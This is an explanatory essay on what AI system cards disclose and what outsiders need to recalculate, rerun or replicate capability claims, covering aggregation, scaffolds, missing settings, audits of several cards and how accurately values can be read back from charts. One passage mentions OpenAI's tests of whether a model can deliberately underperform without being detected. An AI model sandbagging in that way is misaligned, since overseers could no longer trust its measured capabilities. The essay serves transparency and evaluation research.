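# What AI system cards should disclose so that outsiders can reproduce capability claims

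## System cards and three ways to check a capability claim

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report what the model can do, how the developer tested its safety, and why the developer decided to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish them, sometimes under the name model card or model report. Many of the test scores in system cards support capability claims, which are statements that a named model reaches a given level on a given test. Businesses use these claims to choose a supplier, and governments use them to judge whether a model is dangerous. The developer usually runs the test itself, and outsiders see only the result.

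### From two pages to three hundred

The system card began as a shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to every model they release. The main concern was bias. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and people discovered the errors only after the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine sections, including the model's version, intended uses, test data, results for different groups of people, and known limits. The paper included example cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity.

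"Model Cards for Model Reporting" already asks for much of what outsiders still want. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to name the model version, test on data that third parties could obtain, and explain how they estimated uncertainty, for instance by averaging five runs. They doubted that this would be enough, because a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty. They also thought it unlikely that cards would soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading presentations of results, deliberate or not.

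Meta used the term "system card" in February 2022 for a document about a whole product. It argued that the same image classifier can be used to flag harmful posts or to recommend posts, and that a card for the classifier alone covers neither use properly. The US government makes the same distinction in NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), where a model card describes a model and a system card describes an assembled system, often made up of several models. Developers have not kept to this distinction, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. As the AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) points out, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described a product that routed questions among several models, while Anthropic uses the label for a report on a model's abilities, safety tests and release.

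System cards have also grown much longer. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing firm, counted six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, put the Claude 4 card at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the previous one. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to page 316. Capability tests fill about 56 of those pages, and most of the rest cover weapons risks, cyberattacks, and the model's conduct and welfare.

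Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a post on the newsletter Free Systems, counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards and gave an average of about 30,700 words for the system cards. The average across all 22 documents is about 21,600 words, so the higher average presumably covers only the documents that call themselves system cards, with shorter model cards lowering the overall average. At 30,700 words each, at most fifteen of the 22 could be system cards.

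Hardly anyone reads all this from end to end. Mitchell and colleagues had a broad public in mind, including policymakers, software developers and people affected by a model's decisions. Many of these readers now rely on a few specialists. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through OpenAI's November 2026 card section by section, skipping whatever looks as expected. Campsie and colleagues describe his analyses as often book-length, and take the need for them as a sign of how hard the underlying record has become to read. Despite their length, the cards are also hard to compare. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different subsets of the tasks or different settings.

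### What stands behind "80%"

Suppose a system card includes the claim "the model scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark." A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The claim can describe quite different tests, including the one most readers would assume, in which the model got 400 items right and 100 wrong.

A run is one complete pass through the benchmark under fixed settings. Language models tend to answer differently each time, so developers often do several runs and combine them. The combining rule, or aggregation, can affect the score more than the choice of model does. Suppose the model always solves 300 of the items and solves each of the other 200 half the time, independently from run to run. For the same five runs, the expected score is 80% if the developer averages them, 98.75% if an item counts as solved when any of the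 five attempts succeeds, and 61.25% if all five must succeed.

A system card should also state the denominator. If 20 of the 500 items end in a software crash, 400 correct answers are 80% of the full set but 83.3% of the 480 that finished. Some cards omit even the size of the set. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up an internal test of false statements in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and found that the card didn't give the number of test items, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

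A person or program must then grade the answers. For a multiple-choice test, the grader may be a line of code that compares letters. For a long medical answer, it is often another AI model with written instructions, and a developer who changes those instructions can change the score even if the answers stay the same.

The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and lets it take several steps. It can greatly affect scores. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One scaffold let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the first and 98.6% in the second. At low effort,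 it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The effect of reasoning effort therefore depends on the scaffold, and a reader who knows the effort level but not the scaffold cannot correct for the difference.

Test conditions are everything that can change a score apart from the test items themselves. They are the scaffold, effort level, grader, model version, limit on output length, number of attempts, and any safeguards active during the test. Developers can get these details wrong in their own documents. Within three weeks of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level it had reported for the model's best result on one benchmark. It also withdrew its description of a grading change on another, because the published scores came from runs without that change.

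### What each check needs and what it can find

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after launching the model in September 2026. According to TNW, one rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the saved version of the model, the scaffold and the run. That is plausible, but a reader with archived copies of the page could see only that the number had changed and could not work out which value was right.

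An outsider could check a capability claim in three ways. Recalculation recomputes the reported figure from the developer's published data. A rerun repeats the test on the same model under the same conditions. Independent replication tests the same claim with new items or a separately built test.

Scientists have used "reproducible" for all of these, and Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, called the terminology "nonstandard and unsettled". They proposed three kinds of reproducibility, which Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017) summarises. Methods reproducibility means that a study gives enough detail about its procedures and data for someone else to repeat the procedures exactly. Results reproducibility means that a new study, matched to the original as closely as possible, gets the same results. Inferential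 reproducibility means that scientists draw similar conclusions from a replication or from a reanalysis of the original results.

These standards fit AI testing loosely but are still useful. Recalculation requires the developer to meet the first standard for the data, and a rerun requires the developer to meet it for the whole procedure. A rerun that returns the same score is a strict case of results reproducibility. Independent replication gives evidence about the conclusion itself. Two readers can both recalculate a score of 80% on a hacking benchmark and still disagree about what it means, such as whether the model would help a real attacker.

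To recalculate a score, an outsider needs item-level results (the outcome of every item in every run), the aggregation rule and a list of any items left out. Five runs of a 500-item benchmark make 2,500 rows, which is a small file. With it, anyone can find arithmetic mistakes, wrong denominators and mislabeled figures. Anthropic corrected figure labels in three sections of the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it, changing "Mythos" to "Fable". If the file also includes the model's answers, an outsider can regrade them, which would have revealed the misdescribed grading change if it affected any grades.

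Recalculation cannot show that the test itself went wrong. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on September 22 the company revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because the earlier tests were misconfigured. Even a perfect data file from those tests would have reproduced the wrong scores exactly. More generally, *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* rejects re-computation as a definition of reproducibility because running the original code again is only one step in analysing a result.

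A rerun could reveal a misconfiguration of that kind, a lucky run, or a scaffold that differs from its description. But it requires far more, because the outsider must have the same model version, the items, the scaffold's code, every setting, and the grader with its instructions. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* notes that the same code may give different results in a different software environment, so the environment can matter too. Reruns can also be expensive. The twelve results in ARC Prize's table, which cover one model at six effort levels in two scaffolds, cost about $358,500 to produce. Two honest runs usually won't match exactly, so the outsider also has to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

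Rerunning a benchmark cannot detect some errors. If the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers and will reproduce them on a rerun. Testing with new items can reveal this. For independent replication, an outsider needs access to the model and a claim precise enough to test, including, for example, which kind of task the 500 items represent, but does not need the original items.

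A different result on new data can be hard to interpret. Suppose the model scores 80% on the published benchmark and 68% on a freshly written one. It may have memorised the old questions, or the new ones may be harder. Fanelli's later paper *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* argues that, in science generally, results from new data can differ for reasons unrelated to flaws in the original study. Running several other models on both sets would help, since harder questions should lower their scores too. Without such a comparison, a failed replication is weak evidence that the developer made an error.

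### When nobody can repeat the test

Outsiders can rerun a test only if the model is still available, which they can't count on. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Access returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had by then added a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers the requests that the classifier blocks. An outsider who ran a coding benchmark on June 10 and again on July 2 might therefore have tested two different systems under the same name.

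Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was never open to the public. Anthropic gave it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In the public version, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests. Many scores in the system card are for Mythos 5, so someone who repeated one of its biology tests through the public product would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

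A developer can also change a model without withdrawing anything. Fortune (2023) covered a Stanford study of drift in ChatGPT's behaviour, and Zou, one of the researchers, said outsiders could not know how the model itself had changed. Such changes can affect developers' own comparisons too. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch.

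Economists have had the same problem, because many of the large databases they use add records continuously and the same query returns a different dataset a month later. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), nobody can then reproduce the original result from the same data, although a new study can still replicate it. A saved copy of the data would solve this problem, and item-level results serve as that copy for an AI test. They stay fixed when the model changes, and checking them requires neither access to the model nor much money. If a model is no longer available, or few people are allowed to use it, recalculation may be the only check an outsider can make.

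This checks whether the headline figure follows from the record, but the developer still chooses the record. A company could do ten runs, publish a complete file for only the best one, and still pass.

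## What system cards publish today

An outsider can recalculate a score or rerun a test only if the developer has published enough detail. In 2025 a small team checked three system cards against a checklist, and in 2026 a much larger group searched a database of about 100,000 test results for the settings used to produce them. Both found large gaps. The system cards of autumn 2026 fill some of these gaps, but often for some tests and not others.

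### A hundred thousand scores, few settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Thirty organisations supplied the results, through output files from common testing programs, public leaderboards and direct contributions. The group first had to reconcile names, because one source might list a model as "gpt-4" and another as "gpt-4-0613". Reuel and a co-author, Hardy, are the Stanford researchers who later looked for a missing item count in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

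The database over-represents English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models, because its sources do. It also covers far more than system cards, so its overall figures describe public reporting in general. Only the results that developers reported themselves are directly relevant to system cards.

Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result was reported with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this meant only two settings: the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, and the maximum output length. For agents, which are models that take many steps with tools, they also looked for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the evaluation. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 48,698 of these (96.5%) were missing at least one setting.

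Most combinations lacked both basic settings, with the output limit missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. How much this matters depends on the test. An output limit hardly affects a one-letter answer, but it can cut off a long mathematical argument before the model reaches a result. The list of settings also leaves out the random seed and the hardware, so even the 3.5% of combinations with no listed setting missing may not be exactly repeatable.

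For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and limits were missing from every result. This may be because the database's sources have no place for them, so it is weak evidence about any particular evaluator's habits.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both developers and outsiders. The outsiders' entries filled 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' entries filled 0.0%. But these figures cover only what was entered in the database. If a developer mentions an output limit in a footnote and nobody copies it across, the field stays empty. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps belong to the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is a fair point for someone comparing thousands of scores by computer, but someone checking a single score can still open the system card and may find more there.

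Their figure for how well people document benchmarks needs similar care, because it partly reflects how new the platform is. The median benchmark had information for the equivalent of three of 28 fields (10.7%). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description that the group could use to fill in the rest. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained accepts only voluntary entries made on the new platform, and nobody had made any.

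Outsiders can also rarely check one report against another. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party usually seems to be an outsider, since developers were the only source for 15.1% of agent benchmarks and 0.8% of safety benchmarks. Having only the developer's results is a problem for agent benchmarks, because their scores can depend heavily on the scaffold.

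When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores often differed. The database had 181 such groups of scores, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The share was only 7.2% among all of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter, presumably because many of those pairs lacked two scores on the same metric.

Chance could account for some of the disagreements. In the earlier 500-item example, where 200 items were each a coin toss, two single runs under identical conditions would differ by more than five percentage points about 1% of the time. On a 50-item benchmark with the same mix of items, that figure rises to about 43%. Reuel and colleagues apply one threshold to benchmarks of every size, and they acknowledge that it ignores sampling noise. Without the number of items and runs behind each score, a reader can't tell how many of the 94 disagreements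 come from real differences in testing.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

Someone has to read a system card to judge whether its explanations are good enough, even though a database can record which fields are empty. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, assessed the explanations in the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out between April and June 2025. They covered only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, which developers use to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

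The team used STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests that McCaslin helped write. For most tests, two members scored every criterion separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The three cards predate the checklist, so the audit shows what developers chose to report without it.

At least one card met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full for at least one test, and eight of those in full. That total combines the best reporting from all three cards, and the reporting on any single test met considerably fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed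 of their time. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or had written too little about these tests to assess.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some form of the same virology test. Only Google labelled its confidence intervals, but it did not include human scores for comparison, which the other two did.

No card met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them:

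- an example question from the test
- a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation
- a concrete statement of what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion

Outsiders can't rerun a test faithfully without the elicitation details. An example question helps them write new items of the same kind for an independent replication. If the developer never states what evidence would have changed its conclusion, readers who agree on the score can't settle whether the conclusion follows from it.

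In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers could not tell whether the questions required facts or planning, or how long an answer had to be. Developers have reasons to keep such questions private, since the questions may contain dangerous information or leak into training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can publish one example, with parts blacked out if necessary, and keep the rest of the test secret.

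Small changes to a test can also hide progress. OpenAI's card gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score of 59% on the virology test. The card stated that OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI was hardly concealing this difference, but a reader of the card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

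Outsiders can't always fill such gaps afterwards. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts to Google's chart of six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test and Gemini the easier one, so their scores on that test are not directly comparable.

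### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had fixed several of these problems by September 2026. The Astra card uses SecureBio's preferred version of the virology test and states that it has 322 questions. It explains that an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. It also reports that a comparison group of 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. For a test of faulty laboratory protocols, the card states that there were 108 questions and that the comparison group was 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

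The card also shows how refusals affect scores. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology requests, so a low score can reflect refusals rather than inability. For several tests, OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra's first score was 63.33% (38 correct answers) and its second was 90.00% (54). The expert threshold is 80% (48), so whether Astra passes depends entirely on how the 16 questions it declined or only partly answered are counted. A reader who saw only one of the scores would be much more confident than the evidence allows.

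Item counts also let readers check the arithmetic behind a score. Astra's unadjusted virology score of 55.78% would be 179.6 correct answers out of 322, which a single pass through all the questions can't produce. Five passes could, with 898 correct answers out of 1,610, and five also fit the refusal-adjusted score of 63.11%. For the 108 protocol questions, three passes fit the score of 41.36% and five do not. OpenAI may instead have combined the answers in some other way or left out a few questions. Reporting the number of runs beside each score would make this guesswork unnecessary.

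OpenAI reports sample sizes and the type of error bar for some tests. In a section on whether the model can deliberately underperform without being detected, the captions list 400 questions for one test and 50 tasks for another, with three attempts at each. The error bars are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a percentage. A model's three attempts at the same question tend to resemble each other, so an interval that treats them as independent will usually be too narrow. The captions don't indicate whether OpenAI adjusted for this.

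The card also partly covers what would change OpenAI's mind. OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each of its four tests of practical laboratory skill, so readers can see how close each score came. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology. It added that two of those three tests may now be too easy to be useful, and allowed that later laboratory studies with people could change its conclusion.

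### The launch page and its footnotes

Many customers will read the announcement of a new model and never open the system card. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for up to six models in tables, so readers don't have to estimate them from bar charts. The tables give one figure per model and test, without uncertainty intervals. Most of the test conditions are in footnotes, some of which are excellent.

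OpenAI publishes the exact text of the additional instructions it gave Astra for FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. These include avoiding unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup. For a set of medical questions, it names the AI model that graded the answers and the model that answered when Claude Fable 5.1 refused.

Another footnote makes OpenAI's own improvement look smaller. On a test of recent browser vulnerabilities, the table shows 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the lower score to a 300-turn limit and says that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. It also warns that some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so a score of 100% may not be possible. The footnote states that there were 20 vulnerabilities but omits the number of runs. Since 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, the score must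 be an average over several runs or include partial credit.

Other notes are too brief to help outsiders reproduce the results. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of puzzle games, OpenAI says that its scaffold "changes two settings" but doesn't name them, so readers had to look them up in ARC Prize's post. The page also reports a score of 50.0% on "Internal Design Tasks" without saying how many tasks there were or who judged them.

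In every table, OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level. If a developer tests six levels and reports only the best result, that result will sometimes be a lucky run. The tables also don't list which level produced each score, so an outsider trying to reproduce a score would have to test every level.

OpenAI published the proofs, supporting research and verification materials for two new mathematical results about the gaps between prime numbers. Anyone with the training can check the proofs line by line. The page lists no comparable materials for the benchmark scores.

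### Anthropic's autumn cards

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that scores come from the final version of the model unless it notes otherwise, and that it will mark whether each test used Fable or Mythos. An appendix includes the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the model answers using web search. The blocklist presumably covers pages where the model might find the answers, and anyone repeating the test would need it.

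The same card's summary describes a score for factual accuracy as slightly below the previous model's but "within error bars". The summary doesn't specify what the bars represent. A bar that shows a 95% interval is about twice as long as one that shows a standard error, so two scores can appear to overlap with the first kind of bar but not with the second.

Anthropic announced the next versions on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The biology section of their card describes an exercise where experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on open-ended problems. Mowshowitz quotes several of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Giving the count helps because "81%" alone would suggest a much larger group.

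Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biology threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Reed and colleagues found a similar question unanswered in all three cards from 2025.

The card also contains an outside assessment by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models. METR says that it worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then edit the text, and that METR approved the final wording. Its observations date from September 23, more than six weeks before the release, and concern a version that it calls "Model 3 Early" in a separate report. METR based them on its own access to the model and on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. An outsider with the same model version could repeat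 METR's tests, but not the part of the assessment based on what Anthropic told METR.

The table below sets the best examples from these documents beside gaps in the same kind of information.

| Information | Good example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as numbers | Tables on OpenAI's launch page | Tables omit the effort level behind each score |
| Number of items | 322, 108 and 60 questions for three biology tests in OpenAI's card | None for internal design tasks on the launch page |
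| Number of runs | Three attempts per question, stated in captions in OpenAI's card | None in the footnote on the 20 browser vulnerabilities |
| Intervals | 95% Wilson intervals, named in the same captions | Undefined "error bars" in the summary of Anthropic's 5.1 card |
| Settings | Full text of extra instructions for FrontierCode on OpenAI's launch page | Two changed settings for ARC-AGI-3, not named |
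| Grader | GPT-5.4, named for a medical test on OpenAI's launch page | None named for internal design tasks |
| Data to check | Proofs and verification materials for two mathematical results | No answer-by-answer record mentioned for benchmark scores on the launch page |

### The same benchmark in two companies' documents

These differences matter most when a reader compares developers. Anthropic usually takes other companies' scores from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, but sometimes runs the tests itself. OpenAI's launch page also combines scores from several sources. One row of a table can therefore contain results from tests that differ in important ways.

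OpenAI's table, for example, shows 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Fable 5.1 on BenchCAD, a benchmark of computer-aided design. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test, which Anthropic describes in its own card. OpenAI doesn't say in the footnote whether Astra also took the modified test, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models rather than the modifications. The grading change that Anthropic wrongly described in its June card for Fable 5 was also a change to BenchCAD.

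For its 5.1 card, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI instead used Claude scores that the benchmark's developers had reproduced under the official settings for the public leaderboard. On two other benchmarks, the scores in OpenAI's Fable columns come from Mythos. One is ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, where Fable's safeguards would block many of the tasks. OpenAI also dropped ExploitGym's six-hour time limit for its own two models, but says they work fast enough for this to make little difference.

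OpenAI disclosed all of these choices, and a patient reader can trace them from one company's footnotes to the other's system card, but a spreadsheet with only the numbers omits them.

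## How accurately numbers can be read back from a chart

Some system cards give a score only as the height of a bar or a point on a line. An outsider who wants the number has to measure the chart and convert the measurement into a value, which is called digitisation. Medical reviewers do this routinely when they combine results from many studies. *Efficacy of Epimedii Folium and related preparations in experimental osteoporosis*, a review of a herbal remedy for bone loss, took 116 of its 374 comparisons (31%) from graphs because the original papers gave the values nowhere else.

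Researchers have tested how accurate these readings are because reviews depend on them. Nearly all the tests use medical or biological charts, but a bar chart of benchmark scores is read the same way as a bar chart of blood pressures.

### From pixels to values

Turner, Korevaar and colleagues (2023), in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, describe how to use WebPlotDigitizer, a popular program for reading data from charts. The user loads an image of the chart, clicks on two marks on each axis and enters their values. The user then clicks on the centre of each data point, and the program saves a pair of coordinates for each click. If the chart shows a line without separate points, the user has to click on the line directly above the relevant value on the horizontal axis.

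The conversion is simple proportion. Let p be the pixel position of the data point, p₁ and p₂ the positions of the two axis marks, and v₁ and v₂ the values printed beside them. On an ordinary linear axis, the value is

v = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Suppose the marks for 0% and 100% are 400 pixels apart, and the top of a bar is 320 pixels above the 0% mark. The score is then 320/400, or 80%. Each pixel on this axis represents 0.25 percentage points.

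Whether a reader can recover an exact score from a chart depends on the number of items in the benchmark and the range of the axis. If the axis runs from 0% to 100% over 400 pixels, one pixel is worth 0.25 points. In a single run of 100 items, the possible scores are a full point apart, or four pixels, so a reader who knows the number of items can round to the exact number of correct answers. With 500 items, the possible scores are only 0.2 points apart, which leaves a few candidates. If the axis runs from 70% to 90% over the same 400 pixels, one pixel is worth 0.05 points. Shortened axes therefore make digitisation more precise, although they also exaggerate small differences to the eye.

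Charts often use a logarithmic axis for quantities that span a wide range, such as the cost of a test or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Equal distances on such an axis represent equal ratios, and the formula becomes

v = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^((p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁))

On a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 minute to 32 hours (1,920 minutes) over 400 pixels, a point 320 pixels up represents 1,920 to the power of 0.8, which is about 423 minutes, or just over seven hours. Each further pixel multiplies the value by 1,920 to the power of 1/400, an increase of about 1.9%. One pixel therefore covers roughly one second at the bottom of the axis and 36 minutes at the top. On a linear axis from zero to 32 hours, every pixel would cover 4.8 minutes, so the logarithmic axis is more precise for tasks shorter than about four hours and less precise for longer ones.

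Using the linear formula on a logarithmic axis causes a much larger error, turning the same seven-hour point into 25.6 hours. Digitising software doesn't always prevent this. According to *Ycasd*, a paper that introduces the program ycasd and compares it with others, digitize does not handle logarithmic axes, and ycasd handles them only on the vertical axis.

Mistakes in marking the axes affect every value on the chart. If the user clicks two pixels above the 100% mark, the program treats the scale as 402 pixels long instead of 400, and a score of 80% is read as 79.6%. If the user clicks two pixels too high on both marks, every value comes out half a point too low, but the differences between bars stay the same. The gap between two models on one chart is therefore often more reliable than either score.

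### Forty-three graphs with known data

Turner and colleagues tested the procedure on graphs for which they also had the underlying numbers. They chose studies that track an outcome before and after some change. A typical one plots monthly alcohol-related injuries in Chile before and after a stricter drink-driving law. A random sample of 200 such studies contained 230 data series. The publications included the numbers for only ten series, and the original researchers sent those for another 50 on request.

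Turner and colleagues dropped 17 of the 60 series, including five whose individual data points they couldn't tell apart on the graph and three whose numbers did not match the graph. Their results therefore describe 43 fairly legible graphs that agreed with their data. Even among these, only 26 showed a distinct marker for each value. Tick marks appeared on the horizontal axis in 38 and lined up with the data in 23 of those.

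Four of the researchers digitised all 43 graphs after about an hour of training. They read the vertical axis very accurately. For the typical graph, the constant error was at most 0.3% of the data's range, and the scale error was less than 0.5%. Their readings were badly wrong for a few graphs, including one where a value lay above the top of the axis and so was not shown.

People had more trouble with the horizontal axis. Turner and colleagues counted an error as important if it was at least half a time period, such as two weeks in a monthly series. Each person made an error of that size on between 4 and 15 of the 43 graphs (9% to 35%). A common cause was probably tick marks that did not line up with the data, so that the reader could not tell whether a point between two ticks belonged to March or April. Graphs with this problem made up fewer than half of the set but had 24 of the 41 important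 errors. In two other cases the axis had no label for its true starting point, and the program calculated the wrong scale.

Each person also missed data points in between one and seven graphs. Most of these graphs showed a line without markers, where a data point on a straight stretch of the line can't be seen.

Only one of the four people recorded how long the work took. That person averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds per graph, and the slowest graph took just over 16 minutes.

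Turner and colleagues then repeated each study's statistical analysis on the digitised numbers and compared the results with those from the real data. For each series, they estimated how far the outcome jumped at the moment of the change and how much its trend altered afterwards. Four people each digitised 43 graphs, so the two estimates gave 344 comparisons. None of the digitised estimates fell outside the confidence interval calculated from the real data, and only three moved across the usual threshold for statistical significance. All three came from the person who had made the most errors in the time points.

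The errors on the horizontal axis did so little harm mainly because the analysis used the order of the time points rather than their exact dates. It numbered the points 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a point two weeks out of place usually kept its number. Horizontal errors would matter more on a chart that plots benchmark scores against cost, because they would change how expensive a model appears to be.

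The study's error measurements also exclude cases where someone digitised the wrong line on a graph with several lines, because Turner and colleagues asked them to digitise the correct one before measuring errors. That made sense for their purpose, but a system card may show six models in similar colours, and an outsider who picks the wrong line has nobody to point out the mistake.

### Why error bars are harder than scores

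Earlier researchers had mostly tested simpler charts with clearly drawn points or bars. Turner and colleagues summarise several of these tests. Burda and colleagues gave two short scatter plots to 15 people, whose readings differed from the true values by 0.3% to 8.92%. *Extracting data from graphs* (van der Mierden and colleagues, 2021) reports the most useful test for readers of system cards, because it used almost only bar charts and included the error bars. Six people extracted 36 values and their error bars from 22 articles on animal research.

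Van der Mierden and colleagues reported their results as concordance coefficients, which equal 1 when two sets of numbers agree perfectly. The coefficients were above 0.99 for the values and above 0.92 for the error bars. These coefficients measure error relative to the spread of the data, so a high coefficient can still allow sizable errors. If the errors are random, 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 14% of the standard deviation among the values, and 0.92 to about 42%. For benchmark scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, 14% would be 2.8 points. The true errors were smaller than these limits, since the coefficients were above 0.99 and 0.92.

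Error bars are probably harder to read accurately because they are short. Suppose again that a model scores 80% on 500 items. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the score you would get by repeating the test endlessly, is about 1.8 points. On the 400-pixel axis, the bar for the score is 320 pixels tall and the standard error is about seven pixels long. A one-pixel mistake changes the score by 0.3% and the standard error by 14%. The reader also has to locate both ends of the error bar and can misplace each.

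Small values read from a chart can have large relative errors. *A Global Oceanic Dataset of Dissolved Organophosphate Esters*, a collection of measurements of chemicals in seawater, compares digitised concentrations with published numbers. Digitised values above 100 nanograms per litre were 94% to 100% of the published figure, and those below were 100% to 120%. A value listed as 90 might therefore really be 75. In a system card, this would affect charts of rare failures. On an axis from 0% to 100% that is 400 pixels tall, a 2% rate of false statements is a bar eight pixels high, so a one-pixel error changes the reading by an eighth.

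To measure the error that comes from clicking on points, Mikolajewicz and Komarova (2019), in *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research*, plotted 319 random points and read them back with their own software. The errors ranged from −2.00% to 1.37% and averaged zero, and large markers caused no more error than small ones. These results are close to the best that a careful person can expect, because the figures were drawn for the test and had none of the defects that Turner and colleagues found in published graphs.

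The choice of tool makes a large difference. Cramond, O'Mara-Eves and colleagues (2019), in *The development and evaluation of an online application*, made 23 graphs from invented numbers and asked ten people to digitise each one twice, once with their usual method and once with a version of WebPlotDigitizer adapted for reviewers. Most people normally used a ruler on the screen or the measuring tool in Adobe Acrobat. The researchers counted a data point as accurately recovered if at least 80% of the participants came within a twentieth of one axis interval. The adapted tool met this standard for 70% of points and the usual methods for 41%. It also saved nearly six minutes per graph on average.

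The strict standard partly explains why the 70% success rate looks much worse than the results of Turner and colleagues. On an axis with a mark every 10 points, a reading had to be within half a point of the true value, which is two pixels on a 400-pixel axis. Some participants also entered the wrong graph type in the tool, which spoiled all their values for that graph. The sample was small, since only 10 of the 32 people who signed up finished the task.

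### What survival curves can give back

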